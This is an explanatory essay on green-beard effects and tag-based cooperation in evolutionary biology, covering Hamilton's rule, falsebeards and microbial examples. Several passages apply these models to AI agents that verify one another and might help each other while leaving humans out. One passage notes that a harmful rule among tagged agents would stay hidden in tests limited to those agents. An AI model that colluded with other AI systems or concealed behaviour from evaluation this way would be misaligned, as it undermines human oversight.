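# Green-beard effects and tag-based cooperation as models of mutual recognition among AI systems

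## Cooperation, selection and the green-beard thought experiment

In evolutionary biology, the green-beard effect occurs when a gene spreads because its carriers recognise and help one another. Such a gene gives its carriers a visible mark, lets them notice the mark in others, and makes them inclined to help anyone who has it. Biologists devised the idea in the 1960s as a thought experiment about how natural selection works, and for decades most doubted that it mattered in nature.

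The same idea bears on whether AI agents would help one another and leave humans out if they could prove to one another what they are. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions over many steps for a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Developers can run any number of exact copies of such a program, and cryptography can give a distant machine evidence about which program is running. AI agents can be compared to organisms with green beards because copying resembles inheritance and verification resembles a mark that is hard to fake.

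### The donation game

In the donation game, two players each decide whether to help the other. Helping costs the giver c and brings the receiver b, with b greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are these:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Player helps | 2 | −1 |
| Player does not help | 3 | 0 |

A player who withholds help is one unit better off whatever the partner does, yet two helpers get 2 each and two non-helpers get nothing. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, treats the same four payoffs, written b − c, −c, b and 0, as the standard case.

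In evolutionary versions of the game, each player inherits a fixed rule, to help or not to help, rather than deliberating. The payoffs are extra offspring, so a type that does better than average makes up a larger share of the next generation. Suppose a fraction x of the population helps unconditionally and partners meet at random. Hauert shows in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* that helpers and non-helpers have the same chance x of receiving the benefit, but only helpers bear the cost. Helpers average 3x − 1 and non-helpers average 3x.

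In a population split evenly between helpers and non-helpers, helpers have an average payoff of 0.5 and non-helpers 1.5. If everyone has a baseline of ten offspring and payoffs are added to that, helpers average 10.5 offspring and non-helpers 11.5. The helpers' share then falls from 50 per cent to about 47.7 per cent after one generation and 45.5 per cent after two. Non-helpers always average one more offspring than helpers, however few helpers remain, so helpers die out. The population's average payoff is twice the helpers' share, so it falls too, from 2 when everyone helps to 0 when nobody does.

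### Assortment and relatedness

Helping can spread if meetings are not random and helpers meet each other often enough. Suppose the population is still split in half, but helpers meet other helpers 70 per cent of the time, while non-helpers meet helpers only 30 per cent of the time. Helpers now average 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1 and non-helpers average 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so helping spreads. If the figures were 60 and 40 per cent, helpers would average 0.8 and non-helpers 1.2, so helping would decline.

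Assortment is any process by which helpers receive help more often than they would by chance. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009) identifies it as the most fundamental requirement for altruism to evolve, and the source of the assortment hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of a gene that causes altruism and also draws animals to a particular feeding ground. Carriers of the gene then end up together without recognising one another. In practice, kinship is the most important source of assortment, since relatives tend to live close together and carry the same genes.

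Relatedness, written r, measures how much more likely than average the receiver is to carry the giver's gene for the behaviour. Formally, it is a regression coefficient, the covariance between a player's own type and its partners' average type divided by the variance in type, as in *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*. For two types meeting in pairs, r is the rate at which helpers meet helpers minus the rate at which non-helpers meet helpers. In the example, helpers met helpers 70 per cent of the time and non-helpers met them 30 per cent of the time, so r = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

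Relatedness, r, depends on how much more likely than average the receiver is to carry the giver's gene, not on the proportion of genes the two share. If 90 per cent of a population carries a gene, a stranger picked at random will very probably carry it too. Relatedness to that stranger is still zero, because helping strangers at random benefits carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their existing numbers. A receiver who is less likely than average to carry the gene has negative relatedness to the giver.

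The familiar values of relatedness come from family trees. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), the biologist W. D. Hamilton weighted an individual's effects on its neighbours by 1 for members of a clone, one-half for siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for cousins. He later replaced these genealogical coefficients with a more general statistical one, which also covers genetic associations that do not come from shared ancestry.

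### Hamilton's rule

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a behaviour when rB − C > 0, where C is the reduction in the giver's reproduction and B is the increase in the receiver's. In the assorted population above, 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2, which is the margin by which helpers beat non-helpers. With B = 3 and C = 1, the break-even point is r = 1/3, so a gene for helping full siblings spreads but a gene for helping half-siblings does not.

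The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave an older illustration in 1955, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes in The Brains Blog's *2. Relatedness and altruism*. Haldane imagined a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of death. If the child is the carrier's own, or a sibling, the rescue saves five copies of the gene for each one lost. For a first cousin the gain is slight (a one-eighth chance that the child carries the gene, against a one-tenth risk of death), and for a first cousin once removed there is a loss. Haldane added that on the two occasions when he had pulled people out of the water, he had no time to make such calculations. The theory doesn't require anyone to make them, only that the help tends to go to carriers.

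Biologists still argue about how general Hamilton's rule is, and a 2010 paper in *Nature* by Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson reopened the dispute. Birch defends biologist David Queller's version, in which r, b and c are averages over all the interacting pairs in a population. This version is exact, but it describes only the current direction of selection, and all three averages can shift as the population changes. The plain reading of the rule is reliable in the donation game, where payoffs add up, but less so where the benefit of helping depends on what else the partner is doing.

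### A gene with a mark

Hamilton arrived at the green-beard idea by thinking about birds' nests. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, the second of his two 1964 papers, he observed that animals gain by telling close relatives from distant ones, then considered cases where all the relatives are equally close, such as siblings in a nest. If one nestling carries a rare gene for helping, each of its siblings has an even chance of carrying it, so on average half of any help given indiscriminately goes to nestlings without the gene. A nestling that could recognize which siblings had inherited the gene could direct all its help to them.

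Hamilton thought this would require, at the simplest, a "supergene", a cluster of genes passed on as a unit that affects some perceptible feature of the organism, the perception of that feature in others, and the social response to it. He granted that this might sound improbable, but replied that the same objection would apply to assortative mating, in which like mates with like, and which has plainly evolved. If something similar could happen for cooperation, altruism could go much further than family ties allow, though never to the point where one individual valued another above itself. An animal that favoured similar individuals when giving benefits could also direct harm at dissimilar ones.

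Richard Dawkins named the idea in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard, or some other conspicuous label, and a tendency to be especially nice to others who have one. He thought this "possible, but not particularly likely", because it would be a coincidence for one gene to produce both the right label and the right sort of kindness. A gene for green beards, he argued, might just as easily cause ingrowing toenails, and a fondness for green beards might just as easily go with an inability to smell freesias.

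If the coincidence behind a green-beard gene does occur, selection favours the gene. Suppose one individual in a hundred bears it and individuals meet at random. Bearers help only each other, and when two meet, each gives up 1 and receives 3, so bearers average 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Non-bearers neither give nor receive, so they average 0. The bearers' advantage is tiny at first because they seldom meet, but it grows as they become common and reaches 1 when they are half the population. At any frequency p, the advantage is p(b − c), where b is what a bearer receives and c is what it gives up, so it is positive whenever b is greater than c.

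This can look like a contradiction, since random meeting is what ruined the unconditional helpers. Queller argued in 1984 that green beards fall outside Hamilton's rule, because average relatedness between partners in a fully mixed population is zero. The evolutionary biologists Gardner and West (2009) reply in *Greenbeards* that he should have averaged only over those who receive the help. All of them carry the gene, so r = 1 and the rule reduces to b > c. The reply seems right, and it shows that the assortment arises when a bearer decides whether to help, however the partners came to meet.

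Bearers need not be similar in the rest of the genome. Suppose eye colour varies among bearers as much as it does in the general population. A brown-eyed bearer who helps other bearers will then help brown-eyed individuals in proportion to their share of the population, so the genes for eye colour neither gain nor lose on average. The gene for helping gains because only its carriers receive the help. The point of the thought experiment was that altruism needs relatedness at the gene that causes it, and shared ancestry is only the most common way of getting that relatedness.

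A single gene may not need to do all three jobs. In *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, Trubenová and Hager (2019) modelled the mark and helpfulness as separate traits, each varying by degrees, in groups formed at random. They found that helpfulness can increase if the two traits are sufficiently correlated, and that the required correlation falls as the benefit rises and as individuals respond more strongly to the mark. With groups of fifteen, equal variation in both traits, and costs and benefits of equal strength, their formula gives a minimum correlation of about 0.07 when the response is strong. If the response is a tenth as strong, the minimum rises to about 0.71, and if it is a hundredth as strong, no correlation is high enough. However, individuals in this model help everyone in their group equally, and help more when the group as a whole shows more of the mark.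 Trubenová and Hager concede that this is arguably not Dawkins's green beard. In his version, help goes to particular bearers, which leaves it open to exploitation by falsebeards that show the mark and receive help but give none.

### Green beards and kin recognition

A more ordinary reason for animals to help those that resemble them is that they may be related. In what Dawkins called the "armpit effect" in 1982, an animal compares a neighbour's smell, or some other trait, with its own and treats a match as a sign of kinship. *Kin recognition in golden hamsters* (1998) reports that hamsters responded differently to the scent of kin and non-kin, and that growing up with foster-siblings or a foster-mother did not change the response. The hamsters may have compared each scent with their own.

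In both kin recognition and the green-beard effect, an animal decides whom to help by detecting a mark, but the marks indicate different things. A matching smell is evidence of common ancestry, which raises relatedness across the whole genome, including at whatever genes make the animal helpful. Two full sisters have r = 1/2 at the gene for helping and at practically every other gene. A green beard is not evidence of common ancestry. Two bearers from unconnected families have r = 1 at the beard gene and its close neighbours on the chromosome, and zero elsewhere. The green-beard effect depends on linkage, meaning whatever keeps the mark and the helping behaviour in the same individual.

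Green beards are not a form of kin recognition, though the terminology can obscure this. Gardner (2019), in *The greenbeard effect*, classes them as one of three mechanisms of kin selection, alongside discrimination in favour of relatives and the tendency of relatives to stay near one another. "Kin selection" in that broad sense covers any selection through benefits to carriers of the same gene, whereas kin recognition is narrower.

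Kinship and green-beard effects are easy to confuse among AI agents because copies of a single model share everything, including any rule for helping others. Such copies are more like members of a clone than green-bearded strangers. Hamilton assigned members of a clone a relatedness of 1 and expected them to show "the highest degree of mutual altruism", as the cells of an animal's body do. Yet free-living asexual organisms still compete. One reason he gave was that a new mutant has zero relatedness to every other individual at the altered gene, so a selfish mutation has an immediate advantage even in a population of near-identical relatives. Agents from rival developers might have nothing in common except a rule for helping others that follow the same rule, which would make them much closer to green beards. Proof that two agents came from the same developer would establish something like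 kinship, but a green-beard agent would need evidence that the other agent carries the helping rule itself.

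## Four kinds of green beard

In Dawkins's thought experiment, green-bearded individuals help anyone with a green beard and ignore everyone else. Gardner and West point out that this is only one of four kinds of green beard, and that the other three spread under different conditions. A green beard can help bearers or harm non-bearers. Either sort can be facultative, meaning the actor adjusts its behaviour to its partner, or obligate, meaning the actor treats everyone alike but the effect depends on whether the partner is a bearer.

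An obligate helper might release food that only bearers can digest, and an obligate harmer might release a poison to which bearers are immune. Neither has to recognise other bearers. In software, an obligate helper would be a program that published useful data to everyone in a code that only programs of its own kind could read. A program that checked its partner's credentials before sending the data would be a facultative helper.

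### The four conditions

Gardner and West consider a large population in which a share p are bearers and members meet in random pairs. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, as in the donation game. Harming lowers the actor's payoff by a and the victim's by d. A green beard spreads if bearers have a higher average payoff than non-bearers, so comparing the two averages gives the condition for each kind.

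A facultative helper, Dawkins's original green beard, helps only other bearers. Its advantage is p(b − c), which is positive at any frequency p if b exceeds c. An obligate helper loses c at every meeting but receives b only from other bearers. Bearers average pb − c, so the beard spreads only if b/c exceeds 1/p.

Harming benefits no one directly, so the beard spreads if non-bearers lose more than bearers do. A facultative harmer loses a only when it meets a non-bearer, so bearers lose (1 − p)a on average. Non-bearers lose d whenever they meet a bearer, or pd on average. The beard therefore spreads if pd > (1 − p)a. An obligate harmer loses a at every meeting, so its beard spreads only if pd > a.

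| Kind | Bearers' average | Non-bearers' average | Spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facultative helping | p(b − c) | 0 | b/c > 1 |
| Obligate helping | pb − c | 0 | b/c > 1/p |
| Facultative harming | −(1 − p)a | −pd | d/a > (1 − p)/p |
| Obligate harming | −a | −pd | d/a > 1/p |

With b = 3 and c = 1, the bearers' advantage under the two kinds of helping is as follows:

| Share of bearers, p | Advantage, facultative | Advantage, obligate | b/c needed for obligate helping |
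|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | more than 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | more than 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | more than 1.11 |

When one individual in ten is a bearer, an obligate helper wastes nine out of ten acts of help on partners that cannot use them. When nine in ten are bearers, it wastes only one in ten and does almost as well as a facultative helper. Obligate helpers decline when the share of bearers, p, is below 1/3 and spread when it is above 1/3, so the same gene can die out in one population and take over in another that started with more bearers.

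### Negative relatedness

Biologists call a behaviour spiteful if it reduces the reproduction of both the actor and the victim. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour spite when the victim has negative relatedness to the actor, meaning that the victim is less likely than average to carry the actor's gene. The victims of a harming green beard meet this condition because they all lack the gene.

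A bearer's relatedness to non-bearers, r, becomes more negative as bearers become more common. Relatedness is measured relative to the whole population, so a bearer's average relatedness to the population must be zero. Bearers have a relatedness of 1 to one another at the beard gene, so if they make up a share p of the population, then p × 1 + (1 − p) × r = 0, and r = −p/(1 − p). This makes r about −0.11 when bearers are a tenth of the population, −1 when they are half, and −9 when they are nine-tenths.

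These values can be illustrated by removing one non-bearer from a population of 1,000. If there are 100 bearers, their share rises as much as it would from adding about 0.11 of a bearer. If there are 500, the removal has the same effect as adding about one bearer, and if there are 900, about nine. Harming a non-bearer does little for a rare gene because the victim is one of many competitors without it, but it does a lot for a common gene because there are few such competitors.

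In Hamilton's rule, the "benefit" to the victims of a facultative harmer is −(1 − p)d. Multiplying this by the negative relatedness gives +pd, and subtracting the actor's cost of (1 − p)a gives pd − (1 − p)a, the same margin as before. When nine individuals in ten are bearers, r = −9, and selection would favour even an actor that gave up eight offspring to deprive a non-bearer of one. This is because a non-bearer suffers harm at nine meetings out of ten, while a bearer loses fitness by inflicting it at only one in ten.

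Gardner and West note that spite can also be seen as indirect altruism, because harming unrelated individuals reduces the competition that the actor's relatives face. This works only if bearers take the food or space that the victims would have used. The simple model builds that in by counting only shares of the population, but in nature it depends on who lives nearby.

### Starting from rarity

A new gene begins in a single individual, which is a problem for every kind of green beard except facultative helping. A rare facultative helper hardly ever meets another bearer, so it hardly ever loses fitness by helping. A rare obligate helper loses fitness at every meeting and gets almost nothing back. A rare facultative harmer is no better off. Nearly everyone it meets is a non-bearer, so it loses fitness by harming at almost every meeting, while the average non-bearer almost never meets a harmer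 and so loses very little.

An AI agent that verified its partner before helping would be a facultative helper, so in this model the rule could be advantageous even if very few agents had it. But the model leaves out the resources used in checking. If checking reduced an agent's payoff by k at every meeting, the advantage would be p(b − c) − k, which is negative when p is small. With b − c = 2 and k = 0.02, bearers would have to make up more than 1 per cent of the population for the rule to be advantageous.

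According to Gardner and West, the other three kinds can get started because real populations are rarely well mixed. If offspring settle near their parents, a gene can be very rare overall and still be common in one neighbourhood. They modelled a population divided into patches of n individuals. In each generation, each individual has a chance m of moving to a random patch, so a patch receives M = mn migrants on average. The table compares the ratio of benefit to cost, or of damage to cost, that a rare green beard needs in a well-mixed population and in this one. The figures for patches assume large patches, low migration and small payoffs.

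| Kind | Well mixed, 1 bearer in 1,000 | In patches, bearers vanishingly rare overall | In patches with M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facultative helping | more than 1 | more than 1 | more than 1 |
| Obligate helping | more than 1,000 | more than 2 + 2M | more than 3 |
| Facultative harming | more than 999 | more than 1 + 2M | more than 2 |
| Obligate harming | more than 1,000 | more than 2 + 2M | more than 3 |

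With one migrant every other generation (M = 0.5), about half the individuals in a typical bearer's patch are also bearers, even though the gene is extremely rare in the population as a whole. In a well-mixed population with that share of bearers, obligate helping would need b/c above 2. Here it needs b/c above 3, because the neighbours that receive help then compete with the helper's offspring for places in the patch. Local competition favours harming, because nearby bearers are well placed to fill any space a victim leaves.

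In this model, clustering gives the green-beard gene enough other bearers nearby to get past its threshold. It gives no advantage to individuals that help or harm all their neighbours indiscriminately. More migration makes the threshold harder to pass, and with five migrants per patch in each generation, an obligate helper would need b/c above 12.

### Helping green beards in nature

The usual example of facultative helping is *csA*, a gene in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. These amoebae live as single cells until they run out of bacteria to eat, then crawl together by the hundred thousand and form a stalk topped with spores. About a fifth of the cells die making the stalk, and the rest survive as spores. *csA* codes for a protein on the cell surface that sticks to copies of itself on other cells, so the same protein is both the mark and the means of detecting it.

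In *Single-gene greenbeard effects in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, Queller, Ponte and colleagues (2003) mixed normal cells with mutants whose *csA* gene they had disabled. Strassmann and Queller (2011) explain in *Evolution of Cooperation and Control of Cheating in a Social Microbe* that the result depended on the surface. On smooth agar, the mutants were over-represented among the spores, probably because they stuck less firmly and slipped back from the front of the moving mass, where cells go on to form the stalk and die. On soil, which is closer to their natural habitat, the mutants apparently did not hold together well enough to get into the group. Normal cells contributed more than their share to the stalk, but on soil this mostly benefited other normal cells.

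This shows that one gene can do everything a green beard requires. It is weaker evidence that *csA* acts as a green beard in wild populations, because the non-bearers came from a laboratory. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, point out that *csA* does not vary in nature, so wild amoebae cannot use it to tell each other apart. They make a case for *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*, a highly variable pair of adhesion genes. The role of these genes in cheating belongs with the discussion of falsebeards.

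Budding yeast provides a similar example. Cells that express the gene *FLO1* stick together in clumps of hundreds or thousands, which shelter the cells inside from chemical stress. The clumping may be a fairly crude kind of discrimination, though. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017) note in *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* that the known variation in *FLO1* affects only whether a cell can join a clump, and does not sort cells into groups that prefer their own kind.

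Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, tested a different clumping gene, *gsf2*, in more detail. Cells expressing it grew more slowly than cells without it in ordinary conditions but faster in acetic acid, where clumping protected them. When Wu and Han mixed the two types in equal proportions, cells expressing *gsf2* made up over 80 per cent of the clumps after 36 hours and less than 20 per cent of the free-floating cells. Some cells without the gene still got into the clumps, and under acid stress the mixture contained fewer cells with the gene than it would have if the others had been harmless. Even so, when cells without the gene started at about 1 per cent of the mixture, their share fell under acid stress. Unlike *csA*, *gsf2* varies a great deal among wild strains, and eight of the 36 that Wu and Han examined appeared to have a broken copy.

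The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is more selective. When two cells touch, they can fuse their outer membranes and share membrane proteins and fats, but only if both have a surface protein called TraA. Pathak, Wei and colleagues (2013), in *Molecular Recognition by a Polymorphic Cell Surface Receptor Governs Cooperative Behaviors*, tested 17 wild isolates and found that they fell into five groups, with cells almost always exchanging only within their own group. Replacing the *traA* gene in a laboratory strain with versions from other isolates changed the strain's partners accordingly, which is strong evidence that the gene itself determines who exchanges with whom. The exchange can repair a partner, for instance by supplying a missing protein that a cell needs to move. It can also do harm, since strains that could not move stopped mobile strains with a matching *traA* from spreading.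 TraA is therefore a very good recognition mechanism, but whether the exchange helps a cell depends on what its partner has to share.

Some proposed cases involve more than one gene. Gardner and West include male side-blotched lizards with blue throats, which recognise one another by colour and cooperate in pairs to guard mates. Genes that lie far apart in the genome control the colour and the cooperation, and strong selection for the combination keeps them associated.

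#### The Ti plasmid

The best example of obligate helping is in *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, which causes tumours called crown galls in plants. The genes responsible are on the Ti plasmid, a piece of DNA separate from the bacterial chromosome. *Ecological dynamics and complex interactions of Agrobacterium megaplasmids* (Platt, Morton and colleagues, 2014) describes how they work. The bacterium inserts one stretch of the plasmid into the plant's genome. The altered plant cells multiply and begin to make unusual nutrients called opines. The genes for digesting opines are on another part of the plasmid, which stays in the bacterium. Opines leak out to any microbe near the gall, but in the simplest account only bacteria with the plasmid can eat them.

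The plasmid's effects on fitness also fit. *Functions and regulation of quorum-sensing in Agrobacterium tumefaciens* reports that the plasmid greatly reduced the fitness of bacteria in conditions like those of a developing gall, but not after they had a full supply of opines. According to Platt and colleagues, bacteria without the plasmid do better away from infected plants, because there the plasmid does a little harm and brings no benefit.

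Some non-bearers also benefit, however. Platt and colleagues describe *Agrobacterium* strains that can digest opines but do not cause galls, and such freeloaders are common in nature. *Opportunistic Bacteria of Grapevine Crown Galls Are Equipped with the Genomic Repertoire* reports genes for using opines in other bacteria that live in grapevine galls. Unlike ordinary genes, the plasmid can also spread by moving from one bacterium to another, a transfer that some opines trigger. A bearer can thus turn a neighbouring non-bearer into a bearer, which raises p without any bacterium reproducing.

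Dawkins described the biology of these galls in 1982, a few pages after arguing that green beards would not exist in nature. Gardner and West suggest that he overlooked the link. The link is easy to miss because the bacteria have no visible mark and do not choose whom to help.

### Harming green beards in nature

The red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, provides the best-known case of facultative harming. In colonies with many queens, every egg-laying queen has one copy of each of two versions, B and b, of the gene *Gp-9*. Queens with two copies of b die young from the gene's own effects. In *Selfish genes*, Keller and Ross (1998) investigated what happens to queens with two copies of B.

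Keller and Ross took young queens out of their colonies, kept them apart from other queens for three days so that they would begin to mature, and put them back. Workers attacked 61 per cent of the BB queens aged 7 to 10 days and 10 of the 11 aged 11 to 14 days, but none of the 618 returned queens that had a copy of b. When Keller and Ross did not interrupt an attack, the queen always died within 15 minutes. The mark appears to be a smell. Keller and Ross rubbed ten workers against BB queens and returned the workers to their nestmates, which killed four of them. None of the ten workers rubbed against Bb queens died.

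A green beard also requires the attackers to be bearers, and the evidence for this is less clear. In one experiment, 82.5 per cent of the workers around attacked queens carried b, compared with 59.3 per cent of workers in the population. In a second, 79 per cent of workers around attacked queens carried it, compared with 66 per cent around queens that were not attacked. Carriers of b were not more aggressive in general, because they were not over-represented among workers attacking ants of another species. The attackers formed such tight clusters that Keller and Ross could not collect them separately from bystanders, so they could not tell whether workers without b also took part.

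Dang, Cohanim and colleagues (2019), in *Has gene expression neofunctionalization in the fire ant antennae*, say that workers of both types in these colonies kill queens that lack b. Walker, Lacy and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Account of the Breeding Systems of the Fire Ant*, still attribute the killing mainly to carriers. The two accounts may be compatible if carriers influence their nestmates. Walker and colleagues report a similar influence toward tolerance, in which workers from single-queen colonies, all of whom lack b, come to tolerate queens that have it after contact with relatively few carriers.

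Researchers now regard *Gp-9* as part of a supergene, much as Hamilton imagined for a green beard. The supergene contains roughly 600 genes, which stay together because its two versions do not recombine. Keller and Ross explain that the killing helps the supergene because a colony's output depends mainly on its number of workers, not queens, so removing a BB queen leaves those workers to raise the offspring of Bb queens. Walker and colleagues note that female larvae carrying the supergene are also more likely to grow into queens than into sterile workers, so the killing alone does not explain its success.

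#### Bacteriocins

Bacteriocins are a common case of obligate harming. They are toxins that bacteria release and that mostly kill close relatives of the producer. The toxin gene sits next to a gene for immunity, and a cell normally inherits both. *The Weak Shall Inherit* describes this arrangement in the colicins, the bacteriocins of *Escherichia coli*. A cell has to burst to release its colicin, so it dies in the process. *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach* treats this as microbial spite, in which the producer and its victims die and the producer's immune relatives use the resources left over.

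Bacteriocins also provide good evidence for the effect of clustering. *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance evolution* describes experiments in which toxin producers invaded a susceptible *E. coli* population on agar plates, where cells stay put, even when they started as a very small share. In shaken broth, producers had to be much more common at the start. Shaking dilutes the toxin and spreads the food that the killed cells would have eaten among all the survivors. On agar, according to *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions*, a colony that kills its neighbours gets the extra food around it.

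A harming green beard does best when its bearers live close enough together to share the gains but still have non-bearers within range. If producers and susceptible cells live in large separate blocks, they meet only at the edges, and most of the susceptible cells are out of reach. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* notes that both theory and larger-scale experiments support this.

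Gardner and West also count *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside many insects and passes from mother to offspring through the egg. It alters the sperm of infected males so that an egg they fertilise dies unless it is infected too. The sperm are altered whichever female the male mates with, but only uninfected females lose offspring.

### When everyone is a bearer

A facultative-helping green beard that can spread at all keeps spreading until every individual has it. The other three kinds do the same once they pass their thresholds, unless something prevents it. Once every individual has a green beard, it is hard to detect, because there are no non-bearers left for bearers to treat differently.

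In a population made up entirely of bearers, both obligate and facultative helpers go on helping, but their help looks indiscriminate. Obligate harmers still release their toxin, but it may not look like a weapon because it no longer hurts anyone. Facultative harmers stop harming because they never meet a victim. An observer could find no trace of the behaviour, although it would return as soon as a non-bearer arrived. Similarly, if all the AI agents in a group followed a rule of harming only agents without their tag, tests in which they dealt only with one another would not reveal the rule.

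In each of the harming cases above, something preserves non-bearers. Two copies of b kill a fire ant, so b can never replace B completely. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a bacteriocin without producing it, and Gardner and West compare the result to rock-paper-scissors. Producers kill susceptible cells, resistant cells outgrow producers because making the toxin slows growth, and susceptible cells outgrow resistant ones because resistance also slows growth. *Wolbachia* fails to get into some eggs in each generation, and those eggs produce uninfected insects.

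A green beard can also stay visible by having many versions. Gruenheit and colleagues observe that if everybody has the same beard, it carries no information about whom to help. TraA's variants prevent this by dividing the bacteria into groups, so a cell with one version still meets plenty of cells with another.

When a helping gene has spread to everyone, biologists have to create individuals without it to test its effect, as Queller and colleagues did by disabling *csA*. This is routine in microbes but much harder in most animals, which is one reason so many known green beards are microbial. Gardner and West suggest another reason, that microbes have a simpler path from gene to trait, which makes it harder for a mutation to keep the beard while losing the behaviour. They still expect green beards to be rare, but the short list of known cases is poor evidence of how rare, because a green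 beard that had spread to everyone would be the hardest kind to find.

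## Falsebeards, which show the mark without helping

Falsebeards can exploit any green beard that helps, and Gardner gives this vulnerability as the main reason to expect green beards to be rare.

### How falsebeards spread

Suppose again that members of a large population meet in random pairs. A share h are helpers, which bear the mark and help anyone else who has it, a share f are falsebeards, and the rest are non-bearers. A falsebeard receives b whenever it meets a helper and never helps, so it averages hb. A helper receives just as much but loses c whenever it meets anyone with the mark, so it averages hb − c(h + f). Non-bearers average 0.

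Falsebeards therefore do better than helpers by c(h + f), which is positive whatever the shares. Helpers still do better than non-bearers if hb > c(h + f), which is equivalent to b/c > 1 + f/h. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds as long as there are fewer than two falsebeards for each helper.

| Helpers, h | Falsebeards, f | Helper's average | Falsebeard's average | Non-bearer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
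| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

In the first row, the average payoff across the population is 0.10, so helpers and falsebeards are both becoming more common and only non-bearers are declining. A green beard can therefore spread for some time even while falsebeards spread faster. In the last row, helpers do worse than non-bearers. If helpers die out, falsebeards and non-bearers both average 0, so the mark can remain common in a population where nobody helps.

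The decline can be slow. Suppose everyone has the mark, 1 per cent are falsebeards, and payoffs add to a baseline of ten offspring. Falsebeards then average 12.97 offspring and helpers 11.97, so falsebeards take about 55 generations to reach half the population. Over that time, the average payoff falls from 1.98 to 1. This assumes that helpers cannot tell falsebeards from other helpers.

### Linkage as protection

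Falsebeards arise more often when the mark and the helping are loosely linked. In sexual organisms, recombination reshuffles the parents' genes and can separate the two. Suppose one gene produces the mark, a gene on another chromosome causes helping, and individuals carry one copy of each chromosome. If an individual with both genes mates with one that has neither, a quarter of their offspring will be falsebeards. If the two genes instead lie so close together that recombination separates them in only one offspring in 1,000, one in 2,000 will be a falsebeard. Because recombination can separate the mark from the helping, Gardner expects green beards to be relatively more common in asexual organisms.

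If one gene produces both the mark and the helping, recombination cannot separate them, but a mutation might. The best protection is a single molecule that serves as the mark, detects it and causes the behaviour. The *csA* protein of *Dictyostelium* comes close, because an amoeba without it loses both the mark and its ability to hold on to other cells. But holding on is only part of what the amoebae do for each other, and a cell could do that and still avoid dying in the stalk.

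The clumping protein of fission yeast, Gsf2, offers less protection because it does not stick to itself. Wu and Han explain that it binds to galactose, a sugar on the surface of yeast cells. Non-producers, which lack the *gsf2* gene, have the sugar too, so producers can grip them. This is probably how some non-producers got into the clumps. Two producers can grip each other, which may be why producers still made up most of the clumps.

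Human genes affect behaviour through a long chain of development and learning, and a change at any of many points in that chain could remove the helping and leave the mark. Gardner and West criticise several models of human cooperation for overlooking this. The economist Robert Frank proposed in 1987 that cooperators differ from cheats in some observable characteristic, and later writers suggested that cooperators smile and laugh more. Anyone proposing such a model has to explain why a person couldn't smile and then cheat.

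Gardner and West find the same gap in some models of "strong reciprocity", in which people punish those who do not cooperate, even though punishing leaves them worse off. In models by Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, the people who cooperate are always the people who punish. Cooperating therefore works as a mark that protects punishers from one another, which makes punishment a facultative-harming green beard. Someone who cooperated without punishing would escape punishment and also avoid the losses that come from punishing others, so this type should displace the punishers. The criticism seems fair, though it would not apply to a model in which there was a good reason for the mark to be hard to fake.

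Computer programs are more like humans than amoebae in this respect, because a programmer can easily copy a label into a program without copying the rule for helping.

### Are green beards outlaws?

A mutation that stops a bearer from helping can be in a gene other than the green-beard gene. This matters to a long dispute over whether green beards are "outlaws", genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome, as Richard Alexander and Gerald Borgia described them in 1978. A bearer that helps an unrelated bearer reduces its own reproduction, and every gene it carries shares that loss. The receiver has a copy of the green-beard gene but probably not of the others, so it seems that selection should favour any other gene that suppressed the green beard.

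Gardner and West reply by considering a modifier, a gene elsewhere in the genome that changes what the green-beard gene does. Suppose everyone has the green beard and a rare modifier switches off both the mark and the helping. Its carriers no longer lose c, but they also stop gaining b. With b = 3 and c = 1, they average 0 while almost everyone else averages 2, so the modifier dies out. A mutation that switched off the green-beard gene itself would die out too. The outlaw argument includes what a bearer's other genes lose when it gives help but not what they gain when it receives help.

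Now suppose the modifier switches off the helping but leaves the mark, making its carriers falsebeards. They average nearly 3 and everyone else nearly 2, so the modifier spreads. Here too, a mutation with the same effect in the green-beard gene itself would spread just as well, so that gene is not in conflict with the other genes. Mark Ridley and Alan Grafen had addressed the same question in 1981.

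This argument concerns only the direction of selection. Gardner and West acknowledge that genes may respond differently because some vary more than others. The green-beard gene is one of thousands, so most mutations that could stop the helping are probably elsewhere in the genome, where linkage between the mark and the helping cannot prevent them.

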